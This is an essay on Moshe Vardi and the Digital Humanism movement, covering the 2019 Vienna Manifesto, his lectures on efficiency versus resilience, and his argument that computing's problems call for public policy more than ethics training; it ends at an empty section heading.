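# Moshe Vardi and the Digital Humanism movement

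## The 2019 Vienna workshop and the Manifesto

Moshe Vardi is a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas and a co-author of the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a May 2019 statement on how people should shape digital technology. He works on automated reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that uses formal logic to make computers draw conclusions and check hardware and software for errors. He earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1981, managed a mathematics and computer science department at IBM's Almaden Research Center and moved to Rice in 1993, as Vitt wrote in *Technology Is Driving the Future, But Who Is Steering?* (2021). He won the Gödel Prize in 2000 and the Knuth Prize in 2021, two of the best-known honours in theoretical computer science. The biography in Academia Europaea's *Moshe Y. Vardi* credits him with over 750 papers and an IEEE award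 for social and professional responsibility. From 2008 to 2017 he was editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. He used its editorial page to write about how computing affects people outside the profession, and he still writes for the magazine.

Digital Humanism is the view that human values and needs should shape digital technology, not the reverse, and also the movement of people who hold that view. The name comes from *Digitaler Humanismus*, a 2018 German book by the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, as Werthner, Prem and colleagues explained in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022). They distinguish it from the digital humanities, which uses digital tools to study society and culture. "Humanism" refers to the Renaissance, when scholars and artists moved ethics and aesthetics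 away from the divine and towards people, and to the Enlightenment, with its ideals of freedom and human dignity. Critics have accused both of those older movements of assuming European cultural superiority. Werthner and colleagues acknowledge the charge and reply that Digital Humanism opposes the colonial tendencies they see in today's technology.

### Vardi on automation and work before 2019

Vardi's main social concern in these years was employment. In the interview *A World Without Work*, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers asked him how he came to the subject, and he began his answer by mentioning a request from *The Atlantic* for an article on Alan Turing.

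Vardi set out his reasoning most fully in a *Communications of the ACM* editorial about the 2014 meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The MIT economist David Autor had argued there that machines would continue to struggle with tasks that need common sense, adaptability or creativity, because people know far more than they can put into explicit rules. Autor called this difficulty Polanyi's Paradox. Journalists reported his argument with relief. Vardi agreed that mass displacement of workers was unlikely within ten years, but he thought it risky to assume the same barrier would last fifty. Autor himself had noted that computer scientists were building machines that learn from human examples, and such machines do not need anyone to write the rules down.

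Vardi took a second point from Autor, for which the evidence was firmer. Information technology was removing routine office and factory jobs while creating new high-skill ones, but it could not yet replace low-skill workers who deal with people or move around in untidy places. Economists use the term labour polarisation for this loss of middle-skill jobs alongside growth in high-skill and low-skill ones. Autor found the pattern in the United States and in 16 countries of the European Union, but he expected the economy to adjust in the long run. Vardi bet "on disruption rather than on equilibrium and adjustment", citing fifty years of progress in AI but no labour data.

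In February 2016, Vardi predicted in Rice University's release *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016) that machines would be able to do almost any human job within 30 years, and he asked whether the world economy could cope with unemployment above 50 percent. He was about to speak at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, where several other academics gave similar warnings, as Zillman reported in *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work* (2016). He also rejected the usual consolation that people without jobs would be free to enjoy themselves. He did not want such a life even if governments could pay for it, because he believed "work is essential to human well-being". This claim about what makes a life good does not depend on his forecast, and he offered it as a belief, without evidence.

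Vardi knew how unreliable such forecasts are. In a *Communications of the ACM* report from his time as editor, he said that anyone can make a prediction but "correct predictions are difficult," and observed that a new study of technology and jobs came out every month, each with a different answer.

Of everything Vardi published before 2019, his November 2016 editorial, *Globalization, Computing, and Their Political Impact*, is the closest to the Manifesto. In it, he recalled an ACM task force he had co-chaired, which concluded in 2006 that software jobs were not leaving rich countries. He still thought the finding was correct, but he regretted that the group had looked only at its own industry. American manufacturing productivity had roughly doubled between 1995 and 2015 and output was near its record, yet factory employment had been falling steeply since 1995. He traced the Brexit vote and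 the rise of Donald Trump largely to economic grievances of this kind. "Technology is not destiny", he wrote, arguing that public policy played a key role and that computing professionals had a social responsibility beyond their technical work.

### The road to the workshop

Vardi had been advising TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, for more than two years before the workshop. In 2016 its Faculty of Informatics formed a board of five outside experts, including Vardi. The board first met on 12 and 13 December that year to advise the faculty on its research, teaching, staff and "relationship with society", according to TU Wien Informatics' *First meeting of the International Advisory Board* (2016).

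In May 2018 the university gave honorary doctorates to Vardi and the computer scientist Henry Fuchs. At a panel discussion marking the occasion, Vardi complained that Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon were "running the world with almost no regulations", according to TU Wien Informatics' *Global and Societal Challenges for Computer Science* (2018). Hannes Werthner, the faculty's dean, was also on the panel and called for national and international regulation.

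Werthner later traced the workshop to his talks with the advisory board. In an interview with Reisinger (2024), in *Digital Humanism*, he recalled that computer scientists could see how much change they were causing and had "an uneasy feeling about it". They began to ask whether they bore some responsibility for the results, and soon agreed that they could not answer without other disciplines.

### Two days in April

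The First International Workshop on Digital Humanism took place in Vienna on 4 and 5 April 2019. TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics organised it, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund and the city's department for economic affairs, labour and statistics. Over 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society came to hear 12 invited speakers, according to TU Wien's *Summary*. The faculty's advance notice, *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, named only one of the speakers, Vardi.

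The talks were divided into three sessions of four. The first, on the history and impact of information technology, opened with William Aspray, who had edited the ACM task force's report on software jobs. The second was "Humans and Society, AI, and Ethics", and the third was on the "Dynamics of a New World", including internet law and the economics of online platforms. Vardi spoke in the second session, on the afternoon of 4 April. TU Wien's *Program* (2019) gives the title of his talk as "The Next Revolution of Work: Any Lessons Learned?" Mirjam de Bruijn of Leiden University spoke before him about mobile telephony in Africa, and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples spoke after him about machine and human autonomy.

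*Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2019), the faculty's report from the following Monday, records a few of Vardi's remarks on automated work. He asked whether there would be enough new jobs to make up for the old ones, and answered, "Nobody knows." He said automation was changing reality and the question was how to deal with it. Three years earlier he had given a date for machines that could do nearly everything, but in the few remarks reported from Vienna he left the forecast open and focused on the response.

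The programme for the second afternoon included a panel on next steps, followed by an hour to wrap up and discuss a "Vienna Declaration on Digital Humanism". Only Vardi and Werthner are listed for that hour.

### Who wrote the Manifesto

The declaration became a manifesto at the suggestion of Hans Akkermans, a business informatics professor in Amsterdam who sat on the advisory board. Werthner told Reisinger that the group meant it as an "outcry", aimed at decision-makers and at themselves. Participants proposed and discussed the text in the closing session and finished it together online over the following weeks. It is dated May 2019.

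The Manifesto lists 32 authors in non-alphabetical order, with Vardi fourth. The first six are Werthner and the five advisers pictured with him in TU Wien Informatics' *International Advisory Board*, so Vardi's position probably reflects his seat on the board more than his share of the writing. The list includes all 12 invited speakers and two people from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, which helped pay for the workshop. Fourteen authors gave Austrian affiliations and five gave American ones. Neither TU Wien nor Werthner has attributed individual lines to Vardi, and resemblances between the text and his earlier writing do not establish who wrote which parts.

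### The argument and the eleven principles

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that "the system is failing". The problems it lists include monopolies on the Web, extremist opinion spread through social media, filter bubbles, lost privacy and digital surveillance. The manifesto presents the effects of computing as mixed, saying that it both creates and threatens jobs and both produces and destroys wealth.

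The Manifesto argues that technology and humankind develop together, each changing the other. It adds that digital technologies "do not emerge from nowhere". People make choices when they design them, and those choices carry values, economic interests and assumptions about how the world should be, many of them hidden in software that users never see. Because people make these choices, they can also choose differently. The Manifesto concludes that we must shape technologies to fit human values and needs "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans".

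If technology is already changing people, it may also be changing the values by which they are supposed to judge it. The Manifesto in effect responds by appealing to standards older than the computer: the humanist tradition, universal human rights, and the critical reasoning of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in the city between the world wars. It is vaguer about who should shape technology. Werthner acknowledged this when he told Reisinger that it all depends on us, "whoever the 'us' is".

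The *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* then lists eleven principles, two of which are about democracy and rights. One is that digital technologies should promote democracy and inclusion, which will take special efforts against existing inequalities. The other is that privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy, and that social media and online platforms need to be altered to protect them better. The call to alter platforms appears in the 2019 text and in the reprint in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, but not in TU Wien's web version, where the principle now ends after its first sentence.

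Three more concern law and power, and they are the most concrete.

- Effective rules and laws, based on broad public debate, should ensure accurate predictions, fairness, accountability and transparency in software and algorithms.
- Regulators need to intervene with technology monopolies, because these concentrate market power and stifle innovation. Governments should not leave every decision to markets.
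- Humans must go on making the decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights, and must answer for them. Automated systems may support such decisions but not replace the people who take them.

Four principles concern research and professional practice. Computer scientists must work with the social sciences, the humanities and other fields. Universities have a special responsibility because they produce new knowledge and foster critical thought. Researchers in universities and companies must engage openly with the public and reflect on their methods, while defending the freedom of science. Practitioners everywhere share responsibility for the effects of information technology and need to understand that no technology is neutral.

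The Manifesto's remaining two principles call for new curricula that combine engineering with the humanities and social sciences, and for schools to start teaching computer science and its effects on society as early as possible.

Universities can act on much of this themselves. The principles on law and monopolies require government action, but the Manifesto names no particular government, deadline or penalty. James Larus of the Swiss university EPFL, another speaker and co-author, had warned at the workshop that pleas for restraint might have little effect amid commercial competition.

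None of the Manifesto's eleven principles is about employment, though it was a subject of Vardi's earlier work and of his own talk. Jobs appear only once in the Manifesto, in the passage on what digital disruption creates and threatens. The principle on monopolies is much closer to what Vardi had said on the Vienna panel in 2018, though Werthner had said it too. Vardi sees the two subjects as connected. In a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, he argued that the big technology companies employ few people for their size: Detroit's three largest companies were worth $65 billion in 1990 and had 1.2 million workers, while Silicon Valley's three largest were worth $1.5 trillion in 2016 and had 190,000.

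### "To Serve Humanity"

Vardi described the workshop in his July 2019 *Communications of the ACM* column, "To Serve Humanity". The title adapts that of a 1950 science fiction story by Damon Knight, later an episode of *The Twilight Zone*. In the story, aliens arrive at the United Nations promising peace and plenty, and they bring a book called *How to Serve Man* that turns out to be a cookbook. Vardi complained that technology, which ought to serve humanity, sometimes seems to "eat" it.

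He then compared computing with three older sciences. Chemists developed the first weapons of mass destruction in the First World War, and Otto Hahn, who worked on the German programme, wrote of his shame after seeing them used at the front. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed the fusion bomb. According to Vardi, biologists "had the foresight to be proactive". In 1975 about 140 biologists, lawyers and physicians met at Asilomar in California to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, and drew up voluntary safety guidelines.

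Vardi did not say outright which of the three computing resembles. His description of the workshop suggests the chemists and physicists, who were reacting to harm already done, since he wrote that "a deep sense of frustration" with the state of technology and society had brought people to Vienna. The biologists at Asilomar wrote guidelines for themselves, while the Manifesto also calls for laws and regulators. In 2021, Vardi argued that ethics is too narrow a lens for the problem.

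He wrote that the workshop was meant to raise questions rather than answer them, and that computer science alone could not supply the answers. But within weeks the meeting led to eleven principles, several of them firm demands. He added that the participants accepted their "joint responsibility for the current situation and the future", a phrase that also appears in the Manifesto and in the university's summary of the event. Like Werthner, he ended with the people who build the technology, telling his readers that the outcome of the information revolution "depends on us!"

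It is doubtful whether the Manifesto has reached far beyond its first audience. Werthner admitted to Reisinger that the group was "mostly preaching to the choir". By the fifth anniversary celebration in September 2024, the Manifesto was available in nine languages and had more than 1,000 signatures, according to TU Wien's *Public Event* (2024). TU Wien's *Supporters* now lists 1,269 people and 15 institutions. Ten of the institutions are Austrian, including TU Wien, its Faculty of Informatics and its library.

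## Efficiency against resilience: the lectures and book chapters, 2020 to 2024

Vardi's talk at the 2019 workshop was about jobs. A year later, COVID-19 led him to a wider subject. He argued that computing and economics had both pursued efficiency for decades and neglected resilience, and that the pandemic had exposed the harm this had caused. He developed the argument over four years, in lectures for the Digital Humanism Initiative and in a chapter for each of its two open-access books.

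Vardi followed the newspaper columnist William Galston in defining efficiency as the best adaptation to present conditions and resilience as the capacity to adapt when conditions change sharply. A hospital with no spare beds or staff is efficient in an ordinary year but struggles in a pandemic.

### How the argument grew

Vardi (2020) wrote the first version of the argument for computing professionals in *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, a *Communications of the ACM* column written in mid-March and published in May. He complained that computer scientists judge algorithms by the time and memory they use. He called for a new discipline of resilient algorithms but included no economic theory.

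Vardi soon set out the theory and extended his criticism to free markets in *Lessons for Digital Humanism from Covid-19*, a lecture he gave online on 9 June 2020, according to TU Wien's event page. That November he spoke in a session on resilience and sustainability at the third Digital Humanism workshop, whose programme TU Wien has published. His chapter in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, online from November 2021 and dated 2022, combines the column with the economics from the lecture.

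In *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, written for the general public, Vardi (2021) added two disasters to his examples, a winter storm in Texas and the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max. He then taught at the first Digital Humanism Summer School, a course for graduate students and interested professionals. It ran from 19 to 23 September 2022 (TU Wien, *Digital Humanism Summer School*, 2022) and drew 65 participants from 22 countries (TU Wien, *Digital Humanism Summer School 2022*, 2022). In *Lessons from COVID-19*, he gave participants two more examples, just-in-time manufacturing and the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips.

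Much of his chapter in the 2024 textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* therefore comes from these earlier pieces. The main addition is a passage on the crisis of democracy.

### Why animals have sex

In the 2022 chapter, Vardi described efficiency as short-term optimisation and resilience as long-term optimisation. As evidence that nature favours the long term, he cited *Sex as an Algorithm* (Livnat and Papadimitriou, 2016), which starts from a puzzle about computer search.

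Two search methods that programmers use resemble forms of reproduction. Simulated annealing, like asexual reproduction with mutations, makes small changes to a solution. It usually keeps the improvements but sometimes accepts a worse result so that it does not get stuck. A genetic algorithm, like sexual reproduction, combines parts of the better solutions in a population. Simulated annealing has the better reputation, so it is puzzling that nearly all animals reproduce sexually.

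Livnat and Papadimitriou answered that sex breaks up winning combinations. A child inherits only half its genes from each parent, so a gene that does well with one particular partner soon loses it. Selection then favours "mixable" genes, which do reasonably well with many partners. Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates this with two genes, A and B, that have three variants each. Each pairing has a fitness score:

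| Pairing | Fitness |
|---|---|
| A1 with B1, or A2 with B2 | 7 |
| A1 with B2, or A2 with B1 | 1 |
| A3 with B3 | 6 |
| A3 or B3 with any other partner | 4 |

Without sex, the two pairings that score 7 take over. With sex, A1 is often paired with B2, which scores only 1, so A3 and B3 spread instead, even though their pairing scores 6. Vardi concluded that mixable genes help a species cope with disruption, and that "nature prioritized resilience over efficiency".

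Vardi wrote that computational experience had shown that genetic algorithms perform worse, but Livnat and Papadimitriou reported this only as a "general impression" and added "if this is true". They also noted that experts still disagree about what makes sex so advantageous. The Simons Foundation report mentions a bigger gap in the theory, which explains why sexual species should win in the long run if sex survives in the short run, but not why it survives in the short run. Natural selection does not act on future benefits, so a distant benefit to the species cannot by itself maintain a trait with immediate disadvantages. The biology illustrates the trade-off between efficiency and resilience, but it gives no reason to think that human societies should settle it the same way.

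### Sorting with a faulty comparison

Vardi's best evidence from computing is a 2013 sorting experiment by the computer scientist David Ackley. Vardi included it in the June 2020 lecture but left it out of both chapters.

Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order. For a list of *n* items it needs roughly *n*² steps. Merge sort and, on average, quick sort need only about *n* log *n*, partly because they can move an item a long way at once. Ackley's laptop took under ten minutes to quick sort a billion items, which would take years with bubble sort.

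He then had each method sort a shuffled deck of 52 cards using a comparison that gave a random answer 10 percent of the time. He scored each result by adding up how far each card ended from its proper place, so a perfect result scored 0 and a reversed deck 1,352, and he averaged the scores over 1,000 decks. Bubble sort had the smallest error. When he also made the comparison repeat its previous answer half the time, bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, but quick sort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650. Bubble sort did better because it compares cards repeatedly, which corrects many of the mistakes, and moves them a short distance at a time, which limits the damage from the rest.

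Vardi told his audience that bubble sort is robust because it makes redundant comparisons, and that the two fast methods are not. Ackley's own results were more mixed. With purely random faults, the fast methods became competitive once he repeated every comparison six times and took the most common answer. On a long list, that would still take far fewer comparisons than bubble sort. The fix did much worse when the comparison got stuck on its last answer, with errors above 250. Elmenreich (2009) had already tested six sorting methods in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* and found that the efficient ones were generally more vulnerable, though the way a method sorts also mattered. The trade-off in sorting is real, but its size depends on the kind of fault, and a designer can sometimes add robustness with little extra computation.

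PageRank, which Vardi used in every version except the 2021 article, is a weaker example. Google's original method ranked web pages by the number and quality of the links pointing to them. Site owners learned to manipulate it, and an industry of "search-engine optimisation" grew up. PageRank was therefore not resilient to manipulation, but Vardi did not identify a less efficient method that would have been, so the example does not show that efficiency was to blame.

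Vardi acknowledged that engineers have long built systems to survive faults, and that the Turing Award citations for two of them, Jim Gray and Leslie Lamport, mention this work. But he complained that this thinking had not reached the design of algorithms.

### A plea for friction

Vardi had been making a related complaint since 2013. He wrote that computing is dedicated to removing friction, by ending delays and letting everyone reach everything. He asked readers to imagine a mechanical engineer who wanted to eliminate all friction. Anyone would call that ambition insane, because the sensible aim is to have the right amount of friction in the right place.

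His main example was social media. Mark Zuckerberg had made "frictionless sharing" a goal, and Vardi thought the result was filter bubbles, fake news and extreme content. Another example was high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells faster than any person could. Vardi linked it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 600 points in five minutes.

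Yet Vardi also credited low friction for the tools that let people work and socialise remotely in 2020. Removing friction had made society more resilient there. He offered no general rule for telling good friction from bad. His plea for friction is missing from both book chapters, although the 2024 chapter describes "hurdles" to fast transactions as buffers against shocks.

Vardi found a better model in the design of the Internet. The designers of its 1960s forerunner, the ARPANET, made resilience a main goal and achieved it through redundancy, meaning spare capacity and duplicate parts that look wasteful until something fails. When large parts of the economy moved online within weeks in March 2020, the network kept working. Vardi compared this with the stress tests banks have faced since the 2008 financial crisis, which he described as redundancy of capital.

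### Two roads and the price of anarchy

Vardi argued that brittle systems are common, despite their dangers, because a system can be stable without serving society well. He relied on the price of anarchy, a measure that Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed in 1999. It is the ratio between the worst stable outcome of self-interested choices and the best outcome for the group.

The standard illustration goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers go from a suburb to a railway station by one of two roads. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it.

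The short road never takes more than an hour, and it takes less if any driver stays off it. Every driver therefore chooses it, *x* becomes 1, and everyone drives for an hour. No driver can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, the kind of stable outcome the measure applies to.

Now suppose a planner assigns the routes. A share *x* of drivers takes *x* hours and the remaining 1 − *x* take 1 hour, so the average is *x*² + (1 − *x*). This is lowest when *x* is 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers arrive in 30 minutes, and the others still take an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

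*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* gives 4/3 as the maximum for networks in which travel time rises linearly with traffic. The ratio can be higher when travel time rises more steeply. If the short road took *x*¹⁰ hours, everyone would still take it and spend an hour on it, while the best split would bring the average down to about 0.28 hours, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases, so Vardi was right that it can be "arbitrarily high".

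The same paper gives some mathematical support to his plea for friction by showing that adding delays to roads can bring the ratio below 4/3. In the simplest case, a barrier could make the short road take more than an hour whenever more than half the drivers used it. Half the drivers would then stay on the long road, the average trip would fall to 3/4 of an hour, and the barrier would not delay anyone.

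Vardi's 2022 chapter correctly defined the price of anarchy by comparing the worst equilibrium with the social optimum, but his 2024 chapter compared the worst equilibrium with the best one. Pigou's roads have only one equilibrium, so the 2024 definition would give a ratio of 1 and would not reflect the wasted time.

### From games to markets

Vardi used the price of anarchy to qualify the First Welfare Theorem, a central result in economics. The theorem concerns competitive markets in which no buyer or seller can influence prices and nobody imposes costs on others without paying for them. An equilibrium in such a market is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another. Vardi wrote that markets "will tend toward" this equilibrium under certain assumptions, but the theorem does not show that a market will reach it.

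Pigou's roads break the theorem's assumptions, since each driver slows the others down without compensating them. The outcome is also not Pareto-optimal, because the planner's split helps half the drivers and hurts no one. The example shows that self-interest can fail to produce efficiency. Vardi drew a different conclusion from it, that economic efficiency does not guarantee the best interests of society. To apply the result to real markets, he would have to show for each one that people in it impose similar uncompensated harms on one another. Many markets do involve such harms, including pollution and overfishing.

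His conclusion is still true, for a simpler reason. An economy can eliminate all waste and still be far from the greatest total welfare. Suppose one division of goods gives Ann a welfare of 10 and Ben a welfare of 1, while another gives them 8 each. Both divisions can be Pareto-optimal, since moving from the first to the second would hurt Ann, but total welfare is 11 in the first and 16 in the second.

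Vardi's second result comes from Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, who studied how hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium. In 2022 he wrote that they "provide evidence" that some systems take exceedingly long to settle, and in 2024 that they "showed" it. Prices, supply and demand would change long before such a system settled, so he called economic equilibrium "mythical". But the result is about the hardest games. It does not establish whether ordinary markets are among those games, or whether markets come close enough to equilibrium for the theory to be useful.

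The two results are also hard to combine. The price of anarchy compares equilibria with the optimum, so it is of little use for markets if they never reach equilibrium. Neither result concerns resilience in Vardi's sense. Conditions on Pigou's roads never change, so the drivers have no shock to adapt to.

### Storms, aircraft and supply chains

The disasters support his case better, and the Boeing 737 Max is the clearest example. Boeing fitted an old design with more efficient engines, which made the aircraft less stable, and added a flight-control algorithm to compensate. The algorithm relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the software wrongly detected a stall and pushed the plane into a dive. Two planes crashed, and airlines could not fly the model for nearly two years. In this case one can identify the missing redundancy, a second sensor reading, and compare its cost with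 the harm that followed.

Winter Storm Uri killed almost 200 people in Texas in February 2021. It damaged power and water systems that lacked the weatherproofing common in much of the rest of the country. Just-in-time manufacturing has a similar weakness. Factories save on storage by having parts arrive only when needed, which works as long as nothing delays the deliveries. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal and held up billions of dollars' worth of cargo each day it was stuck.

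Trade is a harder case, and Vardi treated it more evenly. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both consume more if each exports what it is comparatively good at making. Vardi credited the past 30 years of freer trade with lifting over a billion people out of extreme poverty, but said it had also made the world dependent on Taiwan for semiconductors. He called Taiwan one of the riskiest geopolitical points, and told his summer school students that Taiwanese companies provided 63 percent of the global semiconductor supply and American companies 12 percent. "More resilience" is not yet a policy without some estimate of how much of the gain from trade would be worth giving up for safer supplies, and Vardi did not try to make one.

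Vardi argued that resilience "requires societal action" and cannot be left to markets, or, as he put it in 2024, not "solely" to markets. He gave the example of car insurance, which he wrote that governments have to force people to buy because it is inefficient, in that customers as a group pay in more than they get back. The example gives his conclusion only limited support. A cautious person can reasonably pay extra to avoid ruin, and many people insure their homes and lives without any law requiring it. Governments usually make car insurance compulsory to protect the people a driver might injure.

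### The crisis of democracy

The 2024 chapter opens by claiming that two of humanity's major risks, the climate crisis and the crisis of democracy, both stem from a narrow focus on efficiency. Its discussion of climate is little more than a warning that COVID-19 may have been a warm-up for that crisis. A separate section covers democracy, mostly in the United States.

Vardi traced the trouble to the years around 1980, when Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan came to power and gave markets a larger role, just as the personal computer appeared. Manufacturers facing stronger competition automated heavily. The resulting labour polarisation, for which he again relied on David Autor, shrank the middle class and widened gaps in income and wealth. Meanwhile the Web and the smartphone gave people more information than they could digest. Technology companies tailored it to each user, who could then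 focus on whatever confirmed their opinions. This deepened the filter bubbles that had formed in American broadcasting after 1987, when regulators dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required stations to present differing views on controversial issues.

The evidence on jobs is better than the evidence on tailored information. Autor's data on jobs showed the same pattern in Europe, though, so that pattern alone cannot explain a crisis that Vardi describes as American. For the effect of tailored information on polarisation, Vardi cited only his own 2018 magazine column, which was about how free online content led to advertising and surveillance and has no data on political opinion.

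The section is also disconnected from the rest of the chapter, since it mentions neither efficiency nor resilience. The Fairness Doctrine could be an example of a buffer that regulators removed, but Vardi did not make that connection or say what would make a democracy more resilient.

### Do efficiency and resilience conflict?

A later Viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM* disputes part of the premise, arguing that resilience conflicts with short-term efficiency but is part of long-term efficiency. It measures efficiency as cost per unit of output and compares two systems that are identical until the managers of one buy backup equipment. That system then costs more to run for the same output. But when a disaster or cyberattack hits both, the unprotected system loses more output, recovers more slowly and costs more to repair, so the protected one can end up cheaper overall.

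Their example is WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. It reached 80 of 236 public hospitals in England and cost the health department an estimated $120 million. Hospitals had already received guidance to install the updates that would have stopped it.

Vardi could accept most of this, since he himself called resilience long-term optimisation. The Viewpoint corrects the impression that more resilience is always better. A second server may pay for itself where a fourth does not, and nobody knows the odds of future attacks well enough to find the exact optimum. The Viewpoint also gives better reasons than car insurance to doubt that markets will provide enough resilience. Managers answer for this year's costs, their competitors may not be investing either, and some of the benefit goes to other organisations.

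### "Computing for the common good"

Vardi closed the June 2020 lecture with a slogan for the movement: "Digital Humanism: Computing for the common good!" The price of anarchy gives him an argument for the second half of it. If sensible individual choices can leave a group worse off than it needs to be, somebody has to look after the group as a whole, which agrees with the Manifesto's position that not every decision should be left to markets.

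The theme also appeared in the movement's teaching. In *Digital Humanism Introduction*, Werthner said that the focus in information technology had been on "automation and efficiency, not resilience", though he may have reached that view independently.

Vardi mostly asserted the connection between resilience and human values. The text of his 2022 chapter does not discuss Digital Humanism. In 2024 he wrote that its essence is the belief that technology must centre on human interests, and in the next sentence he turned to technology's preference for efficiency. The connection is easy to make for a power grid or an aircraft, where failure kills people. It is harder to make in general, because a surveillance network or a monopoly can also be resilient, and the Manifesto objects to both. His example from evolution has the same problem. Sexual reproduction may help a species last, but with no regard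 for the individual animal, whereas the Manifesto appeals to the rights of individual people.

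## Ethics or public policy: the 2021 Gödel Lecture and the Manifesto's demands

Vardi's case for resilience ended with a call for society to act. He discussed what kind of action computing needs in the eighth Vienna Gödel Lecture, "Technology Is Driving the Future, But Who Is Steering?", which he gave online on 27 May 2021. TU Wien holds these lectures each year in honour of the logician Kurt Gödel.

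In the abstract, which Vitt published, Vardi set the benefits of computing, such as the lives that driverless cars could save, against harms that include labour polarisation, disinformation and smartphone addiction. He wrote that the common reaction was to call this an "ethical crisis" and add ethics courses to computing degrees. He thought that view was too narrow and that the real issue was how to deal with technology's impact on society.

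The lecture's subtitle was "From the Vienna Circle to Digital Humanism". The Circle, the interwar group whose critical reasoning the Manifesto invokes, met every week in the office of Moritz Schlick, a philosophy professor at the University of Vienna. Gödel attended as a student. In 1928 its members founded a society to spread a "scientific world conception" through public lectures, and a year later they published a manifesto. Vardi promised to relate his argument to the Circle and to the Vienna Manifesto, but neither the abstract nor the one-line summary from TU Wien Informatics (2021) explains the connection. The link may be that the Circle and the Digital Humanism movement both took academic work to the public. The Circle's kind of reasoning can test claims about what technology does, but it does not settle who should direct its development.

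In an interview, Communications of the ACM's *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, Vardi described one community that does steer its use of technology. Before the Amish adopt a technology, a council of elders asks how it would affect the life they want to lead. Cars would scatter a close community, so the Amish do without them. They accept mobile phones, because people use them to talk to each other, but not smartphones or social media. Vardi was unsure that anyone else could copy this. A large democracy would first have to argue about values, which the elders already agree on. He accepted as much in *Let's Talk AI with Moshe Y. Vardi* (Vardi and Steffen, 2025), saying that nobody is against the public good but "the devil is in the details".

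### The hippies and the surveillance machine

Vardi's preference for policy over ethics builds on his July 2018 column in *Communications of the ACM*, "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet", which explains how the Web came to depend on advertising. In 1984 Stewart Brand, who had edited a well-known counterculture magazine, said at a hackers' conference that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, but also wants to be free, because distributing it keeps getting cheaper. Activists remembered only the second claim, which they preferred.

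Vardi argued that free access became a principle of the early Web, so companies that needed an income became advertising businesses. Users pay higher prices because advertisers add their costs to whatever they sell, and users also give up personal data, which advertisers need to target their advertisements. The result was "a huge surveillance machine". Vardi compared free information to a common pasture that herders ruin because each acts in his own interest, and he asked whether it was too late to drop advertising and build a better Internet.

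Several readers attacked this history in letters to *Communications of the ACM*. Henry Lieberman and Christopher Fry pointed out that copying information does not use it up the way grazing uses up grass, and they blamed "the suits" instead of the hippies. The most damaging objection came from George Rappolt, who argued that a social network is worth little to anyone until their friends have joined, so a new one has to grow quickly, and a free service grows faster than a paid one. Social networks would therefore have turned to advertising without any slogan. Vardi replied that the advertising market arose only because there was no other way to make money from free information, and that blaming the suits did not absolve the people who had demanded that information be free. This does not answer Rappolt's argument that the services would have been free anyway.

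TU Wien Informatics' *How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet* (2018) announced a public discussion of the column in Vienna on 8 November 2018 between Vardi and Hans Akkermans, who later proposed calling the workshop's declaration a manifesto. Both the announcement and the Manifesto, which followed six months later, open with Tim Berners-Lee's remark that "the system is failing". Members of the advisory board were discussing advertising and surveillance together well before the workshop, though the shared quotation does not prove that Vardi supplied it.

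### A public policy crisis

By then newspapers were writing of an ethics crisis in computing. The immediate cause was Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had collected data from millions of Facebook profiles without their owners' consent and used it for political purposes. Universities hurried to set up ethics courses. In January 2019, three months before the workshop, Vardi rejected both the claim that computing had an ethics crisis and the idea that ethics courses were the solution in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*

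Vardi's main example was the car. The Ford Model T went into production in 1908. Crashes now kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has fallen for over a century. He attributed the decline to safer cars, safer roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, and said the solution was public policy, not "ethics training for drivers".

He then applied this argument to "surveillance capitalism", the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's name for making money from personal data. He thought companies were unlikely to give up an enormously profitable business because of ethical qualms. The problem, he argued, was "that it is completely legal in many countries", so critics who called the companies unethical were missing the point. If society found the business offensive, it should pass laws against it. He thought law still needed ethics. People ban the trade in human organs because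 they find it repugnant, but the ban works because governments enforce it.

The car example supports his argument less well than he suggested. Drivers have to learn the rules and show that they can follow them to get a licence, so one of the successes he cites includes training. The example does show that training works better when the law backs it.

Vardi also answered the industry's usual complaint that regulation stifles innovation. Of course it does, he wrote, since "the whole point of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation". He conceded that clumsy rules could do unforeseen damage.

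### From ethics washing to "I was wrong"

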